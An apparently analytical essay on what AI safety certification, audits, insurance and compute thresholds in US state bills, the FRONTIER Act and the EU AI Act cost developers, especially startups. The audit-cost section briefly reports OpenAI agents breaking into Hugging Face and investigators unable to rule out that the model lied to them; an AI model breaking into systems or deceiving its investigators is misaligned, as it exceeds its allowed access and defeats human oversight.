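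The threat of losing a license could make verifiers even more selective. Under the March 2025 draft of SB 813, the attorney general could revoke an MRO's status if a model it had certified caused significant harm. An MRO would have had good reason to reject an unknown startup, because the startup would pay a small fee but could cause an accident that ended the MRO's business.

Ball's collective penalty is also hard on small clients. If the government closed a verifier because of one client's disaster, every other client would need a new certificate to recover its protection. A large lab could afford one, and would have been better able to notice that the verifier was lax. The penalty is meant to keep verifiers honest, but it is most credible when there are many of them. If there were only three, officials might hesitate to close any, since hundreds of developers could lose their protection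 on the same day.

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition among verifiers may fail if only two or three companies develop a certain type of AI, because so few clients can't support several verifiers. They suggest limiting each verifier's share of the market and making it cheaper for developers to switch verifiers. If lawmakers spare startups by restricting certification to frontier developers, verifiers will have few clients and little competition. Including startups would create a larger market, but the startups would have to help pay for it.

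New verifiers also face barriers. *Both eyes open* (2023), which presents a model of regulatory markets, asks whether startups that sell regulatory services could survive without AI companies buying them. In California, AB 1405, signed with SB 813, creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From January 2029, only registered auditors may conduct audits that companies need to comply with state law. The registry may help a startup find a competent auditor, but it also gives new auditors another requirement to meet.

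### Who should pay for the inspection

The AI Frontiers essay objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, giving verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. That reason would be stronger with large clients. A verifier that got 40% of its income from one lab would take a serious risk by failing that lab's model, but it would lose little by failing a startup's model and might even do so to look independent. The same written standard could therefore be stricter in practice for small companies.

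Hadfield and Clark rely on government to keep verifiers from being lenient with the developers who pay them, by measuring verifiers' results and withdrawing their licenses. They also think verifiers would expose competitors who cheated. But they warn that governments may neglect this oversight, as happened with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. A state could instead assign verifiers at random and pay them from a common fund. Startups would get fairer treatment but could no longer look for a cheaper verifier.

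The alternative in the AI Frontiers essay is mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to judge risks accurately. LawAI describes how car insurers have acted as private regulators, for example through safety training and devices that monitor driving. The insurers reduce accidents because doing so lowers their losses and lets them offer cheaper policies.

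Mandatory insurance seems better for small companies than a fixed fee, since premiums should be lower for a product with few users. But it would be expensive for companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause. The startup in the earlier example expected to lose $100,000 a year, although it had a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 million of harm. Full coverage would cost at least $2 million a year, or 20 times its expected loss. The requirement is meant to make the startup pay for the risk it creates, but it would also make entry much harder than a voluntary scheme that the startup could ignore. A requirement to insure only the first $20 million would cost at least $200,000 a year and leave most of the possible harm uncovered. If insurers refused to cover AI, mandatory insurance would amount to a ban.

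Trout (2024) proposes that the government provide the coverage itself and charge developers according to their risk. Only developers whose models exceed a training threshold would have to participate, so most startups would pay nothing.

Frontier developers could also insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, a company that its policyholders own. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Many of the largest American law firms already have such mutuals, even though they compete for clients (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

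A new member of the mutual would gain access to research that it could not afford alone. But its competitors might decide whether to admit it and how much to charge it, and would read reports of its accidents. If large customers began to insist on the mutual's coverage, incumbents would control who could sell to those customers. That would be a barrier to entry even by Stigler's narrow definition, unless the mutual had to admit any developer that met published criteria. A certificate from an independent verifier is safer for newcomers in this respect, even if it costs more.

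### Ways to lower the cost

Lawmakers could make certification more useful to small developers by paying for it, scaling the fees, offering a cheaper version or accepting other states' certificates. The bills include only parts of these measures.

| Remedy | Closest provision in a bill | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded testing | Illinois SB 3444 let developers qualify for its shield by giving a federal agency access to their models | Only frontier developers could use it |
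| Fees scaled to revenue | SB 813's April 2025 amendments let the attorney general set fees to cover the office's costs | No stated link to revenue, and no limit on verifiers' prices |
| Lighter certificate with narrower relief | Connecticut's verification counts in court only for the risks it covers | The relief is only a right to present evidence |
| Recognition across states | Connecticut's SB 5, in its April 2026 version, called for recommendations on reciprocity | No certificate gained recognition |

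A subsidy would have to be large to change the $50 million company's decision. The company saves $500,000 a year by joining, so the state would have to pay $4.5 million of the $5 million cost. That is hard to justify when the company's entire expected liability is $1 million a year. If liability roughly matches the harm the company causes, the inspection costs more than all the accidents it could prevent. The subsidy makes more sense for a startup that could cause far more damage than it could pay for, or when the test results would also help other developers.

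Fees proportional to sales would shift the cost to larger companies. At a rate of 0.1%, the company with $50 million in sales would pay $50,000 and the one with $20 billion would pay $20 million, and both would gain from joining. But if each review costs $5 million, a verifier would lose $4.95 million on the small client, and its $15 million profit on the large client would cover only about three such losses. Verifiers competing for business would try to attract large clients and avoid small ones, so a legislature would have to require them to accept every applicant or make them share the losses through a common fund.

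A lighter certificate avoids both problems because it requires less work. A $100,000 review that removed only a tenth of a developer's liability would break even at $50 million in sales. For a startup whose software writes discharge instructions, the review might cover only dangerous dosing errors, and the legal protection would apply only to claims about those errors. Connecticut's pilot could allow similarly narrow reviews, since each IVO proposes which risks it will assess. A narrow review would also be easier for a new verifier to offer, because the verifier would need expertise in only one kind of risk.

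## Compute thresholds and tiered duties as the answer

The simplest way to spare small developers the cost of an inspection is to exempt them from the law. Most recent bills on frontier AI do this with a compute threshold, based on the number of operations used to train a model, and a money threshold, based on the developer's revenue or spending. In response to the economists' argument, defenders of these bills point out that a fixed cost deters only companies for which it is a large expense, and that a developer above both thresholds will hardly notice the price of an audit.

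The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act rely heavily on this answer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one sponsor, Representative Scott Franklin, as saying the bill focuses only on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" and not on startups. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to pass the bill partly because most AI companies would have no duties under it.

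### What each tier has to do

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties that start at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
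| Large | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register and pay a fee; regularly report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months; respond to the corrections it recommends |

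A large developer's auditor checks only whether the company followed the framework it wrote. An IVO has the harder job of judging whether a very large developer's framework is good enough, which under the bill means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. The IVO sends its findings to the government and the developer at the same time, and the developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond.

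The dollar figures include affiliates, so a technology giant could not avoid being classed as large by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. They are also three-year totals, so a company reaches $50 million by selling about $17 million a year, which is little for one that spends $1 billion on AI development. For most companies, the spending test will therefore determine whether they count as large.

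In exchange, developers get preemption, meaning that states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on them concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers duties states have already enacted, and King describes it as taking precedence over new state laws.

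The text before the U.S. House of Representatives does not shield developers from injury suits. It preserves state laws that apply to everyone, which should include ordinary negligence law, and it lets states regulate how people use AI. Only the IVO gets immunity. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed IVO over a model it had assessed unless they had clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This might help new verifiers enter the market, since few could insure against a billion-dollar claim.

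The preemption clause is narrower than the one in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. That draft would have banned states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against its preemption provision, King reports, and the sponsors narrowed it.

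Congress has not passed the bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee to take it up in September. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, thought Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterm elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that President Trump still opposed regulation.

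The thresholds may also change. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) describes a revised November outline that would require outside evaluations of frontier developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue. That is about three times the July figure, which adds up three years of sales. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

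### Four invented companies

The four companies in the table below are invented. The first sells a small general-purpose model that runs on phones. The second is a research lab that has raised billions of dollars but has almost nothing to sell yet. The third sells a coding model, and the fourth is a very large company with many products. All four also do business in Europe.

| Company | Training operations | Revenue, 36 months | AI spending, 36 months | FRONTIER Act tier | Above $500 million a year in state laws? | EU AI Act |
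|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-model startup | 5 × 10^24 | $60 million | $40 million | None | No | Basic duties |
| Research lab | 3 × 10^26 | $20 million | $3 billion | Frontier | No | Full duties |
| Coding company | 2 × 10^26 | $900 million | $2 billion | Large | No | Full duties |
| Giant | 2 × 10^27 | $60 billion | $50 billion | Very large | Yes | Full duties |

The phone-model startup sells more than the research lab, but it has no federal duties because its model is far below the compute threshold. The defenders' reply fully holds for companies like this one.

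The research lab has spent $3 billion, yet nobody would audit it. It would stay in the lowest tier even if it spent $12 billion, as long as its sales remained below $50 million. King calls this a loophole and suggests counting a developer as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending test. But that could put a carmaker with billions in sales into the top tier after it trained a single frontier model. Dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test would close the loophole without this side effect.

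The coding company would be worse off under the federal bill than under state law. It has never sold more than $500 million in a year, so Illinois does not require it to hire an auditor, but the FRONTIER Act would. A federal law that replaced the state laws could extend audit requirements to smaller companies, even though its sponsors present it as a lighter and simpler standard.

### Which companies the laws cover

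California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds in similar ways, while the European Union set lower ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares them, with Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute went into the best-known models as of May 2026.

| Law | Compute threshold | Money threshold | Models or companies above it in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | $500 million in annual revenue | xAI (Grok 3 and Grok 4) and OpenAI (GPT-4.5) |
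| New York RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Covers frontier models, like the two earlier laws | $500 million in annual revenue for audits | No separate count |
| EU AI Act, basic duties | At least 10^23 | None | No count |
| EU AI Act, full duties | At least 10^25, or designation by the European AI Office | None | About 18 models |

Only frontier developers above SB 53's revenue threshold have the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish basic reports on their models and report serious incidents.

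Two companies is almost certainly an undercount for the state laws. Most leading labs no longer disclose how much compute they use, so Epoch AI can only estimate it. Several models released since May have probably crossed 10^26, and perhaps five to ten companies now have full duties. Nobody has published a list of the FRONTIER Act's very large developers, but it would probably include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These numbers support Franklin's "handful".

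The European threshold covers many more models than the American ones. Meta reported that training its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the European threshold for full duties but not the American ones. Europe also has no revenue test, so a startup with no sales whose model crossed the threshold would have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. If thresholds answer the economists' argument, they do so less well in Europe than in the United States.

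### When computing gets cheaper

A compute threshold that covers a handful of companies today may cover many more later. California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, paired 10^26 operations with a training cost of $100 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $12.5 million in 2030. A well-funded startup could then cross the compute threshold with its first model.

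Under the FRONTIER Act, that startup would enter only the lowest tier, where the paperwork is light. But the maximum penalty for failing to report is the same for developers of every size, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend any frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, unless a hearing or a final order ended it sooner. The giant would still have other products to sell during that time, while the startup might have none.

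As computing gets cheaper, the state laws could cover more companies whose main business isn't AI, because their revenue tests count all sales. A retailer with $2 billion in sales that spent $12.5 million on a model for its own shops would have the full duties, even if the model was years behind the frontier. The FRONTIER Act avoids this because its duties would apply only if the retailer also spent $1 billion on AI development.

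The new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds by regulation, and would have to consider doing so at least every two years. If used promptly, this power should keep small developers below the thresholds as computing gets cheaper. But the bill gives no power to lower a threshold, so companies that lobby the Under Secretary to change one could only reduce the law's coverage. If an official raised a threshold too far, Congress might have to pass another law to correct it.

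### Dangerous models below the threshold

A compute threshold may also miss models that become dangerous without much compute. Newsom gave this reason when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that small, specialized models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of the bill said its fixed threshold might capture routine models and might also miss smaller ones with dangerous abilities.

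Developers can give a small model strong abilities through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. They can also find more efficient training methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly spent only about $6 million on R1, a model that alarmed American legislators in early 2025, although CSIS notes that the total computing behind it seems to have cost far more.

Legislators tried to cover such models in their bills. An early version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the final law does not mention distillation. A law that names one technique can miss models made with another. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which has not passed, would instead cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on a model and more than $100 million on all its models in the past 12 months. That would include some companies whose training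 runs use far fewer than 10^26 operations, but not a startup that has trained only one cheap model.

Whether it is reasonable to exempt small developers depends on how much risk they pose together. Suppose that five large developers each have a 0.2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that forty exempt developers each have a tenth of that chance. The risks would add up to about 1% for the large developers and 0.8% for the exempt ones, so the exemption would leave nearly half of the total risk uninspected. But if each inspection cost $5 million, inspecting the five would cost $25 million and inspecting the forty would cost $200 million, which is ten times as much per unit of risk. These figures are invented, but they show that an exemption can be sensible and still leave a lot of risk in place.

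The exemption is harder to defend for a small company with a very capable model. Shavell's analysis implies that a company that cannot pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. A large developer faces audits and could lose its own assets, while a small one below the threshold may face no audits and have little to lose. The same is partly true of the research lab in the example, because its $3 billion would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe and the bill would not require it to have a framework for protecting its model from theft.

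The European AI Office can designate individual models below 10^25 operations as systemic risks. An early version of SB 53 gave California's attorney general less power. If the attorney general found that smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, they would have had to send the legislature a plan, but could not have covered those developers without a new law. Designation is better for safety, but it makes the rules less predictable for newcomers, because investors cannot be sure that a startup will remain exempt. The FRONTIER Act gives investors that certainty, since no official could bring a company below 10^26 operations under the law.

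King proposes a middle course. The Under Secretary could move the compute threshold in either direction, and a model would also qualify if it scored high enough on demanding tests of dangerous abilities. Developers know how much compute they have used, but they would have to run the tests to find out how their models score, so some of the fixed cost would return for everyone. Congress could limit that cost by requiring the tests only above a lower compute threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP.

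The states would have trouble filling the gap if the FRONTIER Act passed. Its preemption clause protects every company that builds, trains or owns an AI model, including those with no federal duties. For example, Michigan could not require outside evaluations of companies with cheap but dangerous models. If distillation made such models common, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold and the states could not write their own audit rules for developers. The states could still use general laws and rules on how people deploy AI, but these laws and rules usually apply only after a developer has released a model.

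The Secretary of Commerce's emergency power covers part of this gap. By default, an order suspending a model also covers models made by modifying the suspended one and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order binds only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly act with them. An unrelated company that had distilled the model on its own could probably continue.

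### What it costs to cross a threshold

Thresholds may also create a barrier for companies that are already in the market and want to grow. Suppose a company with a frontier model earns 10 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, and an audit costs $5 million a year. If audits start at $500 million in annual sales, as in Illinois, the company needs another $50 million in sales just to pay for the audit. It would earn more by stopping at $500 million than by growing to $540 million.

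A company that expects to double its sales next year will not stop growing to stay below a threshold, and few frontier developers plan to grow slowly. A threshold is more likely to affect a company whose growth has leveled off. Some companies in other industries seem to have stayed small to avoid new duties.

The FRONTIER Act's thresholds should discourage growth less, because a company must spend so much before reaching them. A $5 million annual audit would cost a large developer $15 million over three years, or 1.5% of $1 billion in development spending. The research lab could delay its first product to keep sales below $50 million, but it would lose far more in revenue than it saved.

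The bill would give companies that are already large when it becomes law a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, while a company that became large a few years later would have only 90 days. This is a small barrier to entry by Stigler's definition, since newcomers bear a cost that incumbents do not. A newcomer could reduce that cost by preparing early and studying the frameworks its rivals had already published.

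The registration rules would also require more disclosure from newcomers, since they are usually private companies. A private company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company would only have to name owners with at least 50%.

The definition of AI development spending is also odd, because it includes money spent on security and evaluation. A company that had spent $990 million could be classified as large after spending another $10 million on safety tests. Few companies would cancel tests for this reason, but Congress could easily exclude this spending.

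### Do customers ignore the exemption?

Pressure from customers can make a voluntary certificate compulsory in effect, and it could also undermine an exemption for smaller companies. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the California, New York and Illinois laws may together become a national standard in practice. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate. Buyers may then wonder why a smaller company has no audit report.

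But a threshold also gives the smaller company a good explanation for not having an audit. When the law requires audits only above a certain size, a hospital knows why a small developer has not had one, which it could not know under a voluntary scheme. In court, the startup could also point out that legislators considered companies of its size and decided not to require an audit. This would not decide a negligence case, but it might persuade a jury that going without an audit was not careless.

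For this reason, mandatory duties with a high threshold may put less pressure on small companies than a voluntary certificate open to everyone. This is untested, because the state laws are too new for there to be evidence of what customers ask for.

The duties may affect small companies more directly through their suppliers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab that lets customers fine-tune a model for the first time may have to assess the model again and publish another report. The lab might therefore delay fine-tuning or offer it to fewer customers, and startups that build on its models would have to wait.

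### Exempt from the duties and from the protection

The threshold that decides which developers bear a law's duties can also decide which ones get its legal protection. A small developer that is exempt from the duties may therefore be unable to earn the protection. Illinois's SB 3444 had this effect, because only developers of frontier models could qualify for its protection.

A smaller lab could have qualified for the shield only by training a larger model, even if it had published the same safety protocol or passed a stricter test. The bill would thus have rewarded developers for building the kind of model that most worried legislators. For example, a lab that planned to spend $80 million on computing would have had a reason to spend another $20 million to reach the bill's $100 million threshold, if it valued the shield at more than that extra spending.

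Legislators have three ways to connect a threshold with legal protection. They can limit the protection to the companies that have duties, let exempt companies earn it by volunteering for inspection, or give it to everyone. The table compares these options using the same illustrative figures as before, in which liability is 2% of sales, protection removes half of it, and an inspection costs $5 million a year. The law requires an inspection only of the $20 billion company and exempts the other two.

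| Who can get the protection | Yearly cost for a $50 million company | Yearly cost for an $800 million company | Yearly cost for a $20 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only companies with duties | $1 million | $16 million | $205 million |
| Exempt companies that volunteer for inspection | $1 million (stays out) | $13 million (joins) | $205 million |
| Everyone | $0.5 million | $8 million | $205 million |

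Limiting protection to companies with duties hurts the $800 million company most clearly. It would gain $3 million a year by accepting an inspection, but the law does not allow it to. The $50 million company would not have volunteered at this price, so the exclusion costs it nothing. If a lighter inspection were available for $100,000, smaller companies would lose something too.

The smallest developers could not pay the damages from the kind of catastrophe SB 3444 covered, so they would lose very little by going without its liability shield. The shield would have mattered most to companies that had assets to lose but were too small to qualify.

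Optional entry fixes this for companies that can afford an inspection. It also makes growth easier, because a company that expects to cross the threshold in two years can join early and already have an auditor when its duties begin. But like any voluntary certificate, it attracts risky companies, and customers may come to expect it of every company.

The FRONTIER Act does not let developers below its thresholds opt in. A smaller developer could presumably still hire an IVO, but would get no additional legal protection for doing so. This matters little while the bill contains no liability shield. If Congress added one for companies that passed an assessment, as some developers might ask it to, the thresholds that now protect small companies from costs would also exclude them from the shield.

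Giving the protection to everyone removes the small companies' disadvantage. In the table, the $50 million company even pays slightly less per dollar of sales than the giant, because it has no inspection to pay for. But people harmed by the two exempt companies' products would lose $8.5 million a year in compensation, and nobody would inspect those products in return. By Shavell's argument, these companies may already have too little incentive to take care, and the law would weaken it further.

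Whether protection for everyone is acceptable therefore depends on the kind of protection. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause applies to all developers, and it would modestly benefit the phone-model startup without directly disadvantaging injured people. Current state frontier laws do not cover the startup, but the clause would protect it from future state laws with lower thresholds, and its customers could still sue it. The public would lose the states' power to require audits of small but dangerous models, though Congress could reduce this loss by letting the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold.

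A liability shield is different because it takes compensation away from particular people. Legislators who want to offer one should make it depend on an inspection rather than size, and let any developer apply. They could still make the duties mandatory only for the largest companies. Lighter certificates with narrower protection would help more of the companies that SB 3444 left out qualify for the shield.

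## How large compliance costs are beside the other costs of competing

The examples so far have used an invented price of $5 million for an inspection. If the real price were $50,000, the economists' objection would be much weaker, even for startups. If it were $50 million, a company with $500 million in annual sales would spend a tenth of that revenue on its audit, and the thresholds in the state laws would look too low. Resolving the dispute therefore requires comparing the actual price with what a newcomer has to spend on everything else.

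### Official estimates in the United States

Fiscal analyses of AI bills are of limited help because legislative staff mostly estimate what a bill will cost the government. In the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), staff analyzed a version of the bill that still required large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2030. They expected the state's Department of Justice to need about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight employees and some consultants, but gave no figure for the developers. Staff of the California Senate Committee on Appropriations, analyzing the May 2025 draft of SB 813, noted that a day in court costs the state about $10,500 but did not estimate the cost of a certificate.

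Some of the largest figures in this debate are costs to government. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* cites an estimate that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions about people, would cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. New York's amended RAISE Act includes a provision to defray the Department of Financial Services' cost of handling developers' disclosure statements, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Any charge to developers under that provision would be in addition to the cost of working on their own safety frameworks.

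The closest thing to an official estimate for frontier developers comes from a rule that the federal Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, which would have required developers of very large models to report to the bureau every quarter. According to Rinehart (2025), *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the bureau expected the work to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart divides by 15 and gets 333 hours per company, about a sixth of one employee's year. With only five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each. Three trade groups said the total was much too low, and an executive at a payments company guessed that reporting alone would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year.

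California's study of its new privacy rules is more useful for application companies. Based on answers from people in industry, it estimates that a privacy risk assessment takes 120 hours, which costs each business about $6,800 at an average wage of $56.40. For the rules on automated decisions, it assumes 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000. It estimates that each later year will cost 15% to 30% as much as the first.

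Rinehart thinks these figures are too low, partly because two of the three chatbots he consulted gave much higher ones. This is weak evidence, since the chatbots' estimates for the risk assessment ranged from 90 to 580 hours. His better criticism is that the study assumes a company's own employees do the work, while many small businesses would have to hire consultants. At $148 an hour, one market estimate of consultants' rates, the risk assessment would cost $17,760. A company with its own compliance staff avoids this markup, so the official method leaves out part of small companies' disadvantage.

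### Europe's numbers

The European Commission estimated in 2021 that the AI Act would cost the maker of a high-risk system, such as software for deciding on loans or medical care, at most about €10,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500 for some systems. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the act, repeats other estimates of up to €400,000 per system and up to 17% on top of development costs. Part of this fortyfold gap may come from the Commission's figure being for companies that already follow standard business procedures, which a new company may have to create first.

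The European Commission has since become less confident. In its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), it admitted that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs", because most of the act had not yet taken effect. For evidence, officials surveyed companies that had promised to follow parts of the act early. Only 44 replied, and about half of those had more than 750 employees.

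Their answers suggest that unclear rules are a large part of the expense. Many companies were already training their staff in AI when the act made this compulsory, yet 54% of respondents said they had extra costs because they did not know how much the law required. About a third estimated the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and a sixth at up to €50,000. Officials also used the survey to estimate that the rules for high-risk systems would cost 34% more without agreed technical standards, which the standards bodies had failed to deliver on time. A verifier that publishes precise criteria could therefore save a small company some money even if it charges a fee.

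The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest version of the act then under discussion, as a share of the total investment in a general-purpose model. The share ranged from 0.07% to 1.34% for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules, and its figures predate today's models. But the highest share is 19 times the lowest, and if the higher share belongs to the smaller models, as one would expect, then even by this favorable estimate compliance is a much heavier burden for smaller developers.

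| Estimate | Method | Kind of company | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal reporting rule, 2024 | Officials' guess at total hours, which Rinehart divided by 15 | Developers of very large models | 333 hours | Every year |
| California privacy rules | Hours from industry and the economists' own assumptions, times wages | Businesses under the state's privacy law | About $29,000 to $40,000 | First year; 15% to 30% of that later |
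| AI Act, 2021 | European Commission impact assessment | Makers of high-risk systems with standard procedures | Up to €10,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification | Per system |
| AI Act, 2023 | The Future Society's comparison with investment | Developers of general-purpose models | 0.07% to 1.34% of investment | Per model |
| AI training duty, 2025 | European Commission survey with 44 replies | Early volunteers, many of them large | Up to €10,000 for a third; up to €50,000 for a sixth | Every year |

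Only the last row shows what companies say they have spent. The other rows are forecasts. More data from Europe may take a while because lawmakers have extended the act's deadlines, though they left its main obligations largely unchanged, according to CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026).

### What an outside audit might cost

None of these figures is the price of an audit. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes what it calls the only large worked example, the evaluator METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The work took six days instead of the planned two. METR used one of OpenAI's models to review the activity of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. This used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI supplied for free.

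That inquiry concerned a single incident, and the $400,000 covers computing but not the investigators' time. An audit that only compared documents with a company's practice could cost much less, but a thorough one could cost much more because AI cannot yet replace human investigators. METR's investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them, since a version of it had taken part in the attack. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools to make up for "completely inadequate human time".

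The free credits are also a sign of a possible advantage for large developers. OpenAI presumably pays less to run its own model than it charges customers. A startup whose verifier relied on the same model would have to pay full price.

An audit's depth will also affect its price. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, with higher levels giving more confidence in the findings. The lowest involves some outside testing with limited access and resembles the external evaluations that leading labs already use, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). A law that required only this level would add little to those labs' costs, while a newcomer would have to arrange the testing for the first time.

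The version of the FRONTIER Act before the U.S. House of Representatives would require more than one outside check on large developers. A developer's framework would have to cover how it uses a third party to assess whether its models will cross dangerous thresholds and whether its safeguards work. The developer would also need an annual compliance audit. The auditor would need experience with frontier safety specialists, and neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. Few firms will meet both conditions at first, which should raise audit fees.

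A budget of $10 million a year seems generous but possible. Ten specialists at $500,000 each and computing for a dozen investigations as large as METR's would together cost $9.8 million, though the salaries and the number of investigations are guesses. The $10 million figure is probably too high for a simple compliance audit, but it is useful for comparison because a conclusion that holds at $10 million would also hold at a lower cost.

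### What a frontier model costs

Training a leading model has become far more expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the cost of training at $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) estimates that a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American laws, costs around $100 million. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars per training program for the leading models of 2026, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for a model in late 2027.

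Hardware makes up roughly half to two-thirds of development costs, and research staff a quarter to a half. In a $300 million program, that would mean at least $150 million for hardware and $75 million for researchers. The published costs of training runs also tend to understate the cash a newcomer needs, because they are usually amortized, counting only the part of the chips' working life that the run uses up. A company that buys its own chips has to pay for all of them before it starts, and it later needs more computing power to serve customers.

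The longer a newcomer waits, the more it will cost to train a frontier model. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware and energy cost of the final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. At that rate, a program that cost $300 million one year would cost over $1 billion the next. A $10 million audit makes little difference to a company facing that increase.

### The ratio for a large frontier developer

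An oversight program that costs $10 million over three years equals 1% of the $1 billion in AI spending that brings a developer into the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier. At $10 million a year, the program would cost $30 million over the same period, or 3%.

| Cost of oversight over three years | Share of $1 billion in AI spending | Share of $10 billion in AI spending | Share of $50 million in revenue |
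|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | 0.1% | 20% |
| $30 million | 3% | 0.3% | 60% |
| $100 million | 10% | 1% | 200% |

A company with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in costs depends on investors who have agreed to cover a loss of roughly $950 million, and another $10 million is unlikely to change their minds. The high figures in the last column, which uses the tier's revenue threshold, would matter more if investors stopped funding the company and it had to survive on its revenue, but oversight would then be one of many costs it could not afford.

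A delay could cost more than the audit. A developer that spends $1 billion over three years spends about $28 million a month, so a 30-day review that stopped all its work would cost nearly three times as much as the $10 million program. In practice, the researchers would move on to the next model, and the main loss would be a month of sales. That loss would be hardest on a newcomer with no earlier model to sell.

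The largest developers do not appear very worried about auditing costs. OpenAI supported SB 813 and AB 1405 when Newsom signed them, and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements, according to Xinhua. Like its support for SB 315, this shows at most that OpenAI could easily bear the cost.

### The ratio for an application startup

The comparison is different for a startup with a $5 million budget that wants a certificate under a scheme with no size threshold. The table treats one euro as one dollar for simplicity.

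| Price | Where the figure comes from | Share of the startup's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $17,500 | The Commission's 2021 estimate, with verification | 0.35% |
| $40,000 | First year of California's privacy rules, high end | 0.8% |
| $400,000 | Highest European estimate; also the computing for METR's investigation | 8% |
| $850,000 | A 17% addition to development costs | 17% |
| $5 million | The certificate in the earlier examples | 100% |
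| $10 million | The program for a large frontier developer | 200% |

The highest price for the certificate is more than 500 times the lowest. The lowest is less than the cost of a month of a good engineer's time, while the highest is more than the startup could pay even if it spent nothing on its product. A general argument about fixed costs can't establish which price is closer to the real one.

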